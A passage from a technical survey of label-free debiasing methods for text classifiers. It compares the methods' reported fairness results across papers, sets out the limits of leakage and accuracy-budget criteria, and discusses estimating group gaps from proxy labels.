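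INLP and RLACE are fairly weak baselines on BIOS, where both had little effect in Orgad and Belinkov's tests. Yin and colleagues didn't compare MABR with the demographics detector, which did much better in those tests, or with FairBatch. They also left out the most natural comparison, MABR with discriminators that predict gender labels instead of flags. Testing that version would show how much performance MABR loses by not using gender labels. It might also show that most of MABR's benefit comes from reversing gradients at every layer, whatever the discriminators predict.

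There are also doubts about where some of the numbers come from. The match with the BLIND paper's sufficiency scores on BIOS is not limited to BERT. The second encoder's scores are nearly as close:

| Method | Sufficiency in the MABR paper, "RoBERTa" | Sufficiency in the BLIND paper, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.600 | 1.597 |
| INLP | 1.052 | 1.050 |
| RLACE | 1.362 | 1.361 |
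| JTT | 1.397 | 1.398 |
| BLIND | 0.906 | 0.906 |

These scores suggest that the second encoder was DeBERTa, the name used in the MABR paper's text, rather than RoBERTa, the name used in its tables. They are also much closer than one would expect from separate training runs, since BERT's scores in the BLIND paper had standard deviations between 0.07 and 0.47.

The independence scores don't match. For an ordinary BERT on BIOS, Yin and colleagues report 0.149, and Orgad and Belinkov report 0.01. This may be because Orgad and Belinkov balanced their test set, which makes independence easier to satisfy, while Yin and colleagues don't mention balancing theirs. If Yin and colleagues took the sufficiency scores from Orgad and Belinkov's paper but measured independence themselves on unbalanced data, the two columns of their table would come from different test sets.

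### How many labels does it take to beat DAFair?

Developers who have no protected-attribute labels can sometimes collect a few. In tests by Iskander and colleagues on sentiment classification, DAFair had smaller TPR gaps than INLP, RLACE and IGBP when those methods had up to 100 labels, but larger gaps when they had 1,000. On occupation classification, DAFair's gaps were smaller when the other methods had up to 1,000 labels and larger when they had 100,000.

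If labeling an example takes ten seconds, 1,000 labels for the sentiment task would take less than three hours, so DAFair saves little work there unless the labels are impossible to get. For the occupation task, 100,000 labels would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Labels start to give an advantage on that task somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 labels, a range too wide to help much with planning.

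Semi-DAFair is a version of DAFair that uses the labels. It averages the embeddings of the biographies labelled as women's, and does the same for men's, instead of embedding written descriptions. With few labels, it left smaller gaps than the three projection methods. Averaging may work better on a small sample because it doesn't require fitting a boundary.

More labels did not improve Semi-DAFair, which surprised the researchers. They take this to mean that a small sample is enough. It could also mean that the content of the averages matters less than the penalty itself. Splitting the labelled examples at random, so that neither average represents a gender, would help distinguish these explanations.

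The methods compared with DAFair in this test all edit the embeddings of a finished model. Methods that use labels during fine-tuning, such as the demographics detector, might outperform DAFair with fewer labels. The results also depend on each method's settings. In Orgad and Belinkov's experiments, INLP and RLACE hardly changed BERT's gap on occupations, even with all the labels. Orgad and Belinkov used the original settings for both methods, whereas Iskander and colleagues tuned the number of rounds.

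### Why scores from different papers don't form a ranking

Comparing TPR gaps across these papers isn't a sound way to rank the methods, as the scores for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT show.

| Paper that introduced | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: TPR gap | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND | 86.4% | 13.6 | 77.9% | 26.7 |
| MABR | 86.9% | 13.5 | 77.1% | 24.3 |
| DAFair | 83.4% | 14.7 | 79.2% | 25.3 |

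Before debiasing, the gaps on sentiment already differ between the papers by up to 2.4 points, almost as much as the 2.7-point improvement BLIND achieved there in its own paper. Orgad and Belinkov also trained for ten passes through the data, while Iskander and colleagues trained for one, which probably explains some of the difference in accuracy on BIOS.

BLIND appears in all three papers, so its results show how much the set-up matters. On sentiment with BERT, it reduced the gap by 2.7 points in its own paper, 4.1 in the MABR paper and 2.7 in the DAFair paper. On BIOS, the gap rose by 0.1 points in the first two papers and fell by 0.9 in the third. MABR's gap on sentiment is 13.7 points and the demographics detector's is 12.4, but that order could easily reverse in a shared test.

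Such a ranking can't include LVR because there is no TPR gap measurement for it on any of these datasets. Comparing it with the others would require assuming that low leakage leads to small gaps.

### Hiding the group without treating it equally

Shen and colleagues tested that assumption with methods that use labels. They kept the text encoder frozen and trained a small network on top of it. For BIOS the encoder was BERT, and for sentiment it was DeepMoji, a model pretrained on tweets. They measured leakage and the TPR gap for each method over five runs.

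| Method | Sentiment: leakage | Sentiment: TPR gap | BIOS: leakage | BIOS: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive, across classes | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within classes | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

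Gate trains the network on balanced data and gives it the protected attribute as an extra input, so an attacker can always recover the attribute. It still had one of the smallest gaps on both tasks. The contrastive method that mixes groups across classes had the lowest leakage by far, but on BIOS its gap was slightly larger than with no debiasing. FairBatch cut the sentiment gap by three-quarters without making the attribute any harder to recover.

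The contrastive methods are the most relevant comparison for LVR because they also pull together embeddings from the same class, though they use protected-attribute labels to mix the groups as well. On BIOS, the two methods lowered leakage by 13 and 22 points, but neither meaningfully reduced the TPR gap. On sentiment, which has only two classes, both reduced the gap a great deal. The researchers' tests with fewer occupations suggest that contrastive methods struggle as the number of classes grows. LVR might behave differently because it trains an adapter inside the encoder and uses a different loss, but a fall in leakage on BIOS is not enough to show that its predictions became more equal.

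Shen and colleagues also found little correlation between low leakage and small gaps (0.07 on sentiment and −0.22 on BIOS). These figures are less precise than they look. They fitted a distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 artificial points from each group of methods, but drawing more points adds no information. The correlations rest on only eight methods, most of which have nearly the same leakage on BIOS. Individual cases, such as Gate, are more convincing than the correlations.

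### How a gap can exist with no leakage

A small example shows that even perfect hiding is not enough. Suppose an encoder gives every biography one of two embeddings, A or B, and the classifier answers "surgeon" for A and "nurse" for B. The data contain 100 people of each kind:

| | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 90 | 10 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 90 |
| Female surgeons | 60 | 40 |
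| Female nurses | 40 | 60 |

Each embedding is shared by 100 men and 100 women, so a probe cannot predict gender from it better than chance. The classifier also labels the same share of men and women as surgeons. But it recognises 90% of the male surgeons and only 60% of the female ones, a TPR gap of 30 points, because the embeddings describe women's jobs less well.

This could easily happen with dialect. An encoder trained on little African-American English may misclassify the sentiment of many tweets written in it, and removing all information about the dialect from the embeddings would not make it more accurate. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that fair representations lead to equal accuracy if the best decision rules for the two groups are close. They are not close in the example, because 90% of men with embedding A are surgeons, compared with 60% of women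 with the same embedding.

The reverse case, high leakage with a small gap, needs only a classification layer that ignores what the embedding contains.

### When the classification layer hides the problem

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied this second case in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on BIOS after scrubbing, subsampling or oversampling the training data. Subsampling discards biographies of the more common gender in each occupation, and oversampling repeats those of the less common one. They then froze the encoder and retrained only the classification layer on the original data.

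The table shows how easily a probe can extract gender from the embeddings (higher scores mean easier extraction). It also shows the correlation between the TPR gaps and the share of women in each occupation.

| Training data | Ease of extracting gender | Correlation before retraining the layer | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
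| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the correlation but made gender only slightly harder to extract. Retraining the classification layer on the original data brought most of the correlation back. Evidently the encoder still contained the gender information, but the layer had stopped using it. When the researchers froze RoBERTa from the start and trained only a classification layer on subsampled data, the correlation fell even further, to 0.15.

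Orgad and colleagues conclude that bias returned in every model, but their sufficiency scores don't fully support this. The score was 1.32 after subsampling and retraining, compared with 9.70 for the model trained only on the original data, so most of the improvement remained by this measure.

The large effect of subsampling also seems to contradict the earlier RoBERTa experiments on bias transfer, in which balancing men and women in each occupation barely changed the classifier. The results probably differ because those experiments used biographies without pronouns. When pronouns are present, balancing makes them useless for predicting an occupation, so the classifier is less likely to rely on them. When pronouns are absent, other differences in wording can still skew its predictions. The two studies also measured bias differently, which may also contribute to the discrepancy.

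Leakage predicts unequal treatment better on some tasks than on others. On BIOS, the ease of extracting gender explained about 5% of the variation in the total size of the TPR gaps, and 45% after the researchers retrained the layer. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it explained 82% before any retraining. Each figure comes from many runs of only a few kinds of training, so one unusual method could change it considerably.

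Leakage is therefore better evidence about what a classifier could do than about what it does now. If someone later retrains the classification layer or uses the encoder for another task, low leakage leaves the new layer with less information about the protected attribute. That is an advantage for a method like LVR, but it is separate from having equal error rates across groups.

A low score on a word-association test has the same limitation. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) show that a model's associations between protected attributes and loaded words can be independent of how fairly it performs.

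### What a common test would need

No single experiment includes LVR, BLIND, MABR and DAFair together with the best methods that use labels, but some of the tools for running one exist. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues put BLIND and other debiasing methods into one Python package that works with a widely used library for language models. Shen and colleagues ran their experiments in another shared package, fairlib.

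An experiment comparing methods with and without protected-attribute labels should use the same encoder, training schedule and data for every method, and measure leakage and true positive rate (TPR) gaps on the same models. For leakage, it should also report how well a probe could predict the protected attribute from the task class alone. It should run each method at several debiasing strengths, because a 12-point TPR gap at 82% accuracy and a 13-point gap at 84% don't show which method is better.

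Comparing each label-free method with a version of itself that uses labels would be especially useful. BLIND already has such a version, which uses a demographics detector. Outside fine-tuning, Shao and colleagues compare H-SAL with SAL, which uses labels. A version of LVR with labels could pull the average embeddings of men and women closer together within each class. Each comparison should also include a version with random labels or flags, to detect improvements that come from the added loss alone.

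The test would need many more runs than these papers used. On sentiment with BERT, DAFair's gap was about one point smaller than BLIND's, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 2.4 points between runs. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, more than the difference itself. If the true difference is about one point, each method would need about 28 runs for the difference to be twice its standard error.

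Finally, the test should include attributes other than gender and dialect. No comparison of error rates for BLIND, MABR or DAFair covers age, religion or political views, although methods without labels are meant for such attributes. LVR has scores for age, but they come from PAN16, where the oldest group has only six people.

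## How can settings be chosen and results checked without labels?

Researchers can test a label-free method with the protected-attribute labels they withheld during training, but a developer who has no such labels can't. The developer still has to choose how strong to make the debiasing and can't directly check whether it worked. Task accuracy doesn't show which strength to choose or whether the debiasing reduced bias.

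### The same predictions can be fair or unfair

Suppose a classifier reads the biographies of 100 surgeons and recognises 80 of them. The developer has the texts, the true occupations and the predictions, but knows nothing else about the surgeons. Here are two ways of dividing the same people into groups of 50:

| Group | Recognised | Missed | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 | 80% |
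| Men | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Under 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 and over | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The TPR gap is zero for gender and 40 points for age. Any score that uses only the correct answers and the predictions is the same for both groupings, so it can't distinguish a fair result from an unfair one. Collecting more biographies wouldn't help. The developer needs either group labels or an assumption about how the groups relate to the texts, and gender labels alone wouldn't reveal the age gap.

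### Why the most accurate setting is a bad choice

Developers usually try several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out from training. This works badly for debiasing because the validation set normally contains the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well on both.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, studied this on the bird photographs also used to test JTT. As their network stopped relying on the background, it got better at classifying birds in unusual places but temporarily worse at the much more common birds in their usual places, which lowered average accuracy. A developer who stopped training at the first drop would have kept a more biased model. For JTT and two other methods, the setting with the highest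 validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracy about as low as ordinary training did, or lower.

A ratio called the price of unawareness measures how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing settings without group labels. It divides the best worst-group accuracy that any tested setting achieves by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best average accuracy. If the two figures were 80% and 60%, the price would be 1.33. A price of 1 would mean that choosing without labels did not lower worst-group accuracy.

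*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a similar problem on photographs of celebrities. When researchers chose models by average accuracy, many methods that try to infer the groups did worse than ordinary training. Both studies used images with strong shortcuts, so the results may differ for text.

### Accuracy budgets

BLIND, DAFair and MABR avoid this trap by deliberately giving up some accuracy. Their rule is to take the strongest setting $s$ that keeps accuracy above a fixed share $\tau$ of a reference accuracy:

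$$s^{*} = \max\{\, s : \mathrm{Acc}(s) \geq \tau \, \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\}.$$

For BLIND, Orgad and Belinkov set $\tau$ to 95% of the best accuracy they achieved, and chose the highest $\gamma$ and lowest temperature that met that threshold. For DAFair, Iskander and colleagues required 97% of the original model's accuracy and applied the same rule to the methods they compared it with. For MABR, Yin and colleagues trained for as many passes through the data as they could while keeping 98% of the best accuracy.

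The table shows how much accuracy BERT lost with each method and how the TPR gap changed. The lowest allowed accuracy is approximate because it is calculated by applying each paper's rule to the test accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | Task | Original accuracy | Lowest allowed | Accuracy after debiasing | Change in TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND | BIOS | 86.4% | 82.1% | 82.6% | +0.1 |
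| BLIND | Sentiment | 77.9% | 74.0% | 76.1% | −2.7 |
| DAFair | BIOS | 83.4% | 80.9% | 82.3% | −2.4 |
| DAFair | Sentiment | 79.2% | 76.8% | 77.2% | −3.6 |
| MABR | BIOS | 86.9% | 85.2% | 85.7% | −3.4 |
| MABR | Sentiment | 77.1% | 75.6% | 76.6% | −10.6 |

An accuracy budget limits the damage to the task but doesn't guarantee any reduction in bias, as BLIND's result on BIOS shows. Using a budget to choose the debiasing strength also relies on stronger debiasing reducing bias, which it doesn't always do. For example, a budget of 3% or 5% would have allowed Leteno and colleagues to raise their penalty strength from 1 to 100, even though that widened the TPR gap.

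A budget also doesn't control which groups lose accuracy. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 texts falls from 80% to 76%, which adds 40 errors and uses all of a 5% relative budget. If all 40 errors fall on a group with 100 of the texts, that group's accuracy drops from 80% to 40%.

### Labels behind the label-free rules

Orgad and Belinkov's rule can be applied without labels, but they used labels to develop it. They plotted accuracy and bias scores for different values of $\gamma$ and temperature, and based the rule on their finding that both scores tended to fall as debiasing grew stronger. They then used the rule on the same two tasks. Iskander and colleagues also used those tasks, so neither paper shows that the rule works on a new one.

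Orgad and Belinkov also balanced their validation data so that each class had the same mix of groups, which requires group labels. This matters most for the sentiment task, where they had skewed the training tweets so that dialect helped predict sentiment. An ordinary validation sample would have the same skew. A model that stopped relying on dialect would then lose more accuracy, and the same 5% limit might allow only a weaker debiasing setting.

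The papers on BLIND and MABR also mention a criterion called distance to optimum, which combines accuracy and bias:

$$\mathrm{DTO} = \sqrt{(\mathrm{Acc}_{\max} - \mathrm{Acc})^2 + F^2}.$$

Orgad and Belinkov calculate $F$ as the average of their fairness measures, so it requires labels. Both papers state that they chose settings without a labelled validation set, so the role this criterion played is unclear.

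### JTT and attempts to replace its labels

JTT uses group labels to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues used the worst group's error rate in a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training the first model, how often to repeat its errors, and other settings such as the learning rate. They call these labels essential. Repeating each error once is the same as ordinary training, so they point out that JTT should do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough. Without the labels, developers can't tell which setting helps the worst group, so they can no longer count on this.

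*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes a substitute. It takes a deliberately biased model and sorts the validation examples by their right answer $y$ and by the biased model's prediction $y_b$. The score for a candidate model is its average accuracy over these cells:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,y_b} \mathrm{Acc}(y, y_b),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose there are 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons, and the biased model gets 900 of each right. A candidate that makes exactly the same predictions has 90% accuracy but scores only 50%, because it gets nothing right in the two cells of errors. Another candidate gets 850 of the 900 easy examples and 50 of the 100 hard ones right in each class. Its accuracy is also 90%, but it scores 72%.

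The score is useful only if the examples the biased model gets wrong correspond to the neglected group. In the earlier surgeon example, about four-fifths of the surgeons the word-counting classifier missed were men, so a better score could come mostly from recognising more men. BIOS would also have 28 × 28 = 784 cells, many of them probably empty or nearly empty.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, 2024) divides the data into inferred environments in which the shortcut has different strengths, then selects settings by accuracy in the worst environment. Its worst-group accuracy is reportedly close to the best achievable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid having to set a debiasing strength. They split each class into two clusters according to how the loss on each example changed during training, then repeat the examples in the smaller cluster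 until the two are the same size. This still assumes that the smaller cluster contains the people for whom the model performs poorly.

### LVR and H-SAL

Masoudian and colleagues fixed LVR's strength at $\lambda = 0.1$. They set the weight of earlier batches to $\omega = 0.3$ because that value "performed best across all datasets" in a grid search, but they don't say whether "best" refers to accuracy, leakage or both. They do say they chose the adapter size by task performance. If they used probe scores to choose $\omega$, they needed labels to select it, even though LVR trains without them.

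This could have made the results look somewhat better but is unlikely to explain them, because LVR lost only a small part of its reduction in leakage when the memory of earlier batches was removed.

The fixed $\lambda$ is a bigger problem for anyone using LVR on a new task. The printed formula sums distances over the batch, whereas training code usually averages the task loss. If the LVR code also sums the distances but averages the task loss, doubling the batch size would roughly double the weight of the regularization at the same $\lambda$ of 0.1.

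Developers using H-SAL have to choose how many directions to remove. Shao and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how strongly each direction in the text embeddings varies with the profiles. If the values were 10, 9, 8, 1 and 0.9, a developer would remove three directions. In the example they plot, however, the values decline gradually. They recommend an accuracy budget for such cases, and used 50 directions in their main experiments. Even a sharp drop would show only how many directions the text and profiles share, not how many relate to a protected attribute.

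### How large a validation set needs to be

Orgad and Belinkov and Iskander and colleagues both recommend collecting a small validation set with protected-attribute labels. "Small" depends on the number of classes. If a classifier recognises 80% of both men and women in an occupation, and the set contains $n$ of each, the measured gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}.$$

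With 50 men and 50 women for each of the 28 occupations in BIOS, a perfectly fair classifier would show a root-mean-square gap of about 8 points by chance. An ordinary BERT's gap is about 14 points.

With 500 women and 500 men per occupation, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.5 points, but 28 occupations would need 28,000 labels. The actual number would be higher because developers can't pick out the women in advance. At the proportions in BIOS, they would have to label about 3,400 surgeons to find 500 women. Comparing two settings on the same people takes fewer labels than measuring either gap precisely, because some of the chance variation cancels out.

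The sentiment task has two classes and two dialect groups, so a validation set with 500 examples of each combination would need only 2,000 labels. But the projection methods beat DAFair on this task with just 1,000 labels, so a developer who can collect a good validation set for sentiment may do better by using some of its labels to debias the model.

The final check also needs examples that the developer did not use to choose the settings. Orgad and Belinkov searched 20 combinations of $\gamma$ and temperature. If a developer measured the gap for all 20 and kept the combination with the smallest gap, part of that combination's apparent advantage would be luck.

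### Guessing the groups

If no one can supply labels, a developer can estimate them from a proxy, such as a name, an address or the text itself. Even random errors in these estimates can hide much of a gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 surgeons, 146 are women and 854 are men. If the proxy labels 90% of each group correctly, the group it labels as women contains 131 women and 85 men. The true rates are 54.5% for women and 71% for men, but the measured rates are 61.0% and 70.7%, which shrinks the gap from 16.5 points to 9.7.

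*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds the same kind of mixing when auditors put guessed race into a regression. This mixing shrinks the estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when most guesses are right.

A proxy for gender can make a gap look too large if its mistakes aren't random. Suppose a classifier recognises 60 of 100 female surgeons and 70 of 100 male ones. A proxy based on wording labels 20 of the recognised women as men and 10 of the missed men as women. The measured rates are then 44% for women and 82% for men, so a 10-point gap looks like 37 points. This is a danger with text because the proxy and the classifier may both respond to the same words. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) predicts that this overlap will be normal inside a company, where the available proxies include the classifier's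 own inputs. It estimates what share of a set of people belongs to each group, without trying to label individuals correctly.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and Mao, 2018) compares two ways of estimating disparity from a proxy that gives each person's probability of belonging to a group. The first assigns a person to a group if the probability passes a threshold. In the paper's mortgage data, with location as a proxy for race, this generally overestimated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. The second counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a person in one group and 0.3 in the other. This tended to underestimate the disparity, because it misses any difference in outcomes between people from different groups who have the same probability. Running both gives some idea of the uncertainty, but the true value need not lie between the two estimates.

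Equal treatment of the guessed groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment of the real ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves this even for a proxy that always makes the most likely guess. For example, take four kinds of biography, each written by 100 people:

| Share who are women | Proxy's guess | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Woman | Surgeon |
| 60% | Woman | Nurse |
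| 40% | Man | Surgeon |
| 10% | Man | Nurse |

The classifier looks fair when measured by guessed gender, because it labels half of the people guessed to be women and half of those guessed to be men as surgeons. But it labels 130 of the 200 actual women (65%) as surgeons and only 70 of the 200 actual men (35%).

A more cautious approach is to calculate every gap consistent with the available data. If a developer knows only that the classifier found 686 of 1,000 surgeons and that 146 of the 1,000 are women, the classifier could have found all of the women or none, so the rate for women could be anywhere from 80 points below the rate for men to 37 points above it. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) narrows such ranges by combining separate datasets, such as one that links the classifier's inputs to its predictions and another that links some of those inputs to protected attributes.

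These problems also affect the published results. The race results for BLIND, DAFair, MABR and LVR are proxy-based estimates, because they rely on dialect labels that a model assigned.

### Which attributes researchers have tested

The tests of label-free methods cover only a few attributes.

| Method | Attributes tested |
|---|---|
| BLIND, DAFair and MABR | Gender (two groups), dialect as a proxy for race (two groups) |
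| LVR | Gender (two groups), dialect as a proxy for race (two groups), age (five groups) |
| H-SAL | Gender (two groups), country, display name, reputation, engagement |
| JTT, in its original text experiments | Social groups mentioned in a comment, including religious ones |

JTT's evaluation comes closest to a test on religion. Its dataset of online comments labels mentions of Muslims, Christians, other religions and five other identities. These labels describe whom a comment is about, not what its author believes. The main score is the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups, so it doesn't show how JTT affected the religious groups specifically.

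None of these papers tests debiasing for an author's religion or political views. Orgad and Belinkov list religion among the biases they didn't investigate, and Masoudian and colleagues point to a lack of suitable datasets with several attributes.

Testing each attribute separately can also miss gaps between combinations of attributes. LVR's tests on PAN16 cover gender and age, but with a separate probe for each. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 younger women, 50 of 100 older women, 50 of 100 younger men and 90 of 100 older men. The rate is 70% for women, men, younger people and older people, even though older women are 40 points behind older men. PAN16 has the labels needed to check for such gaps, at least in its larger age groups.
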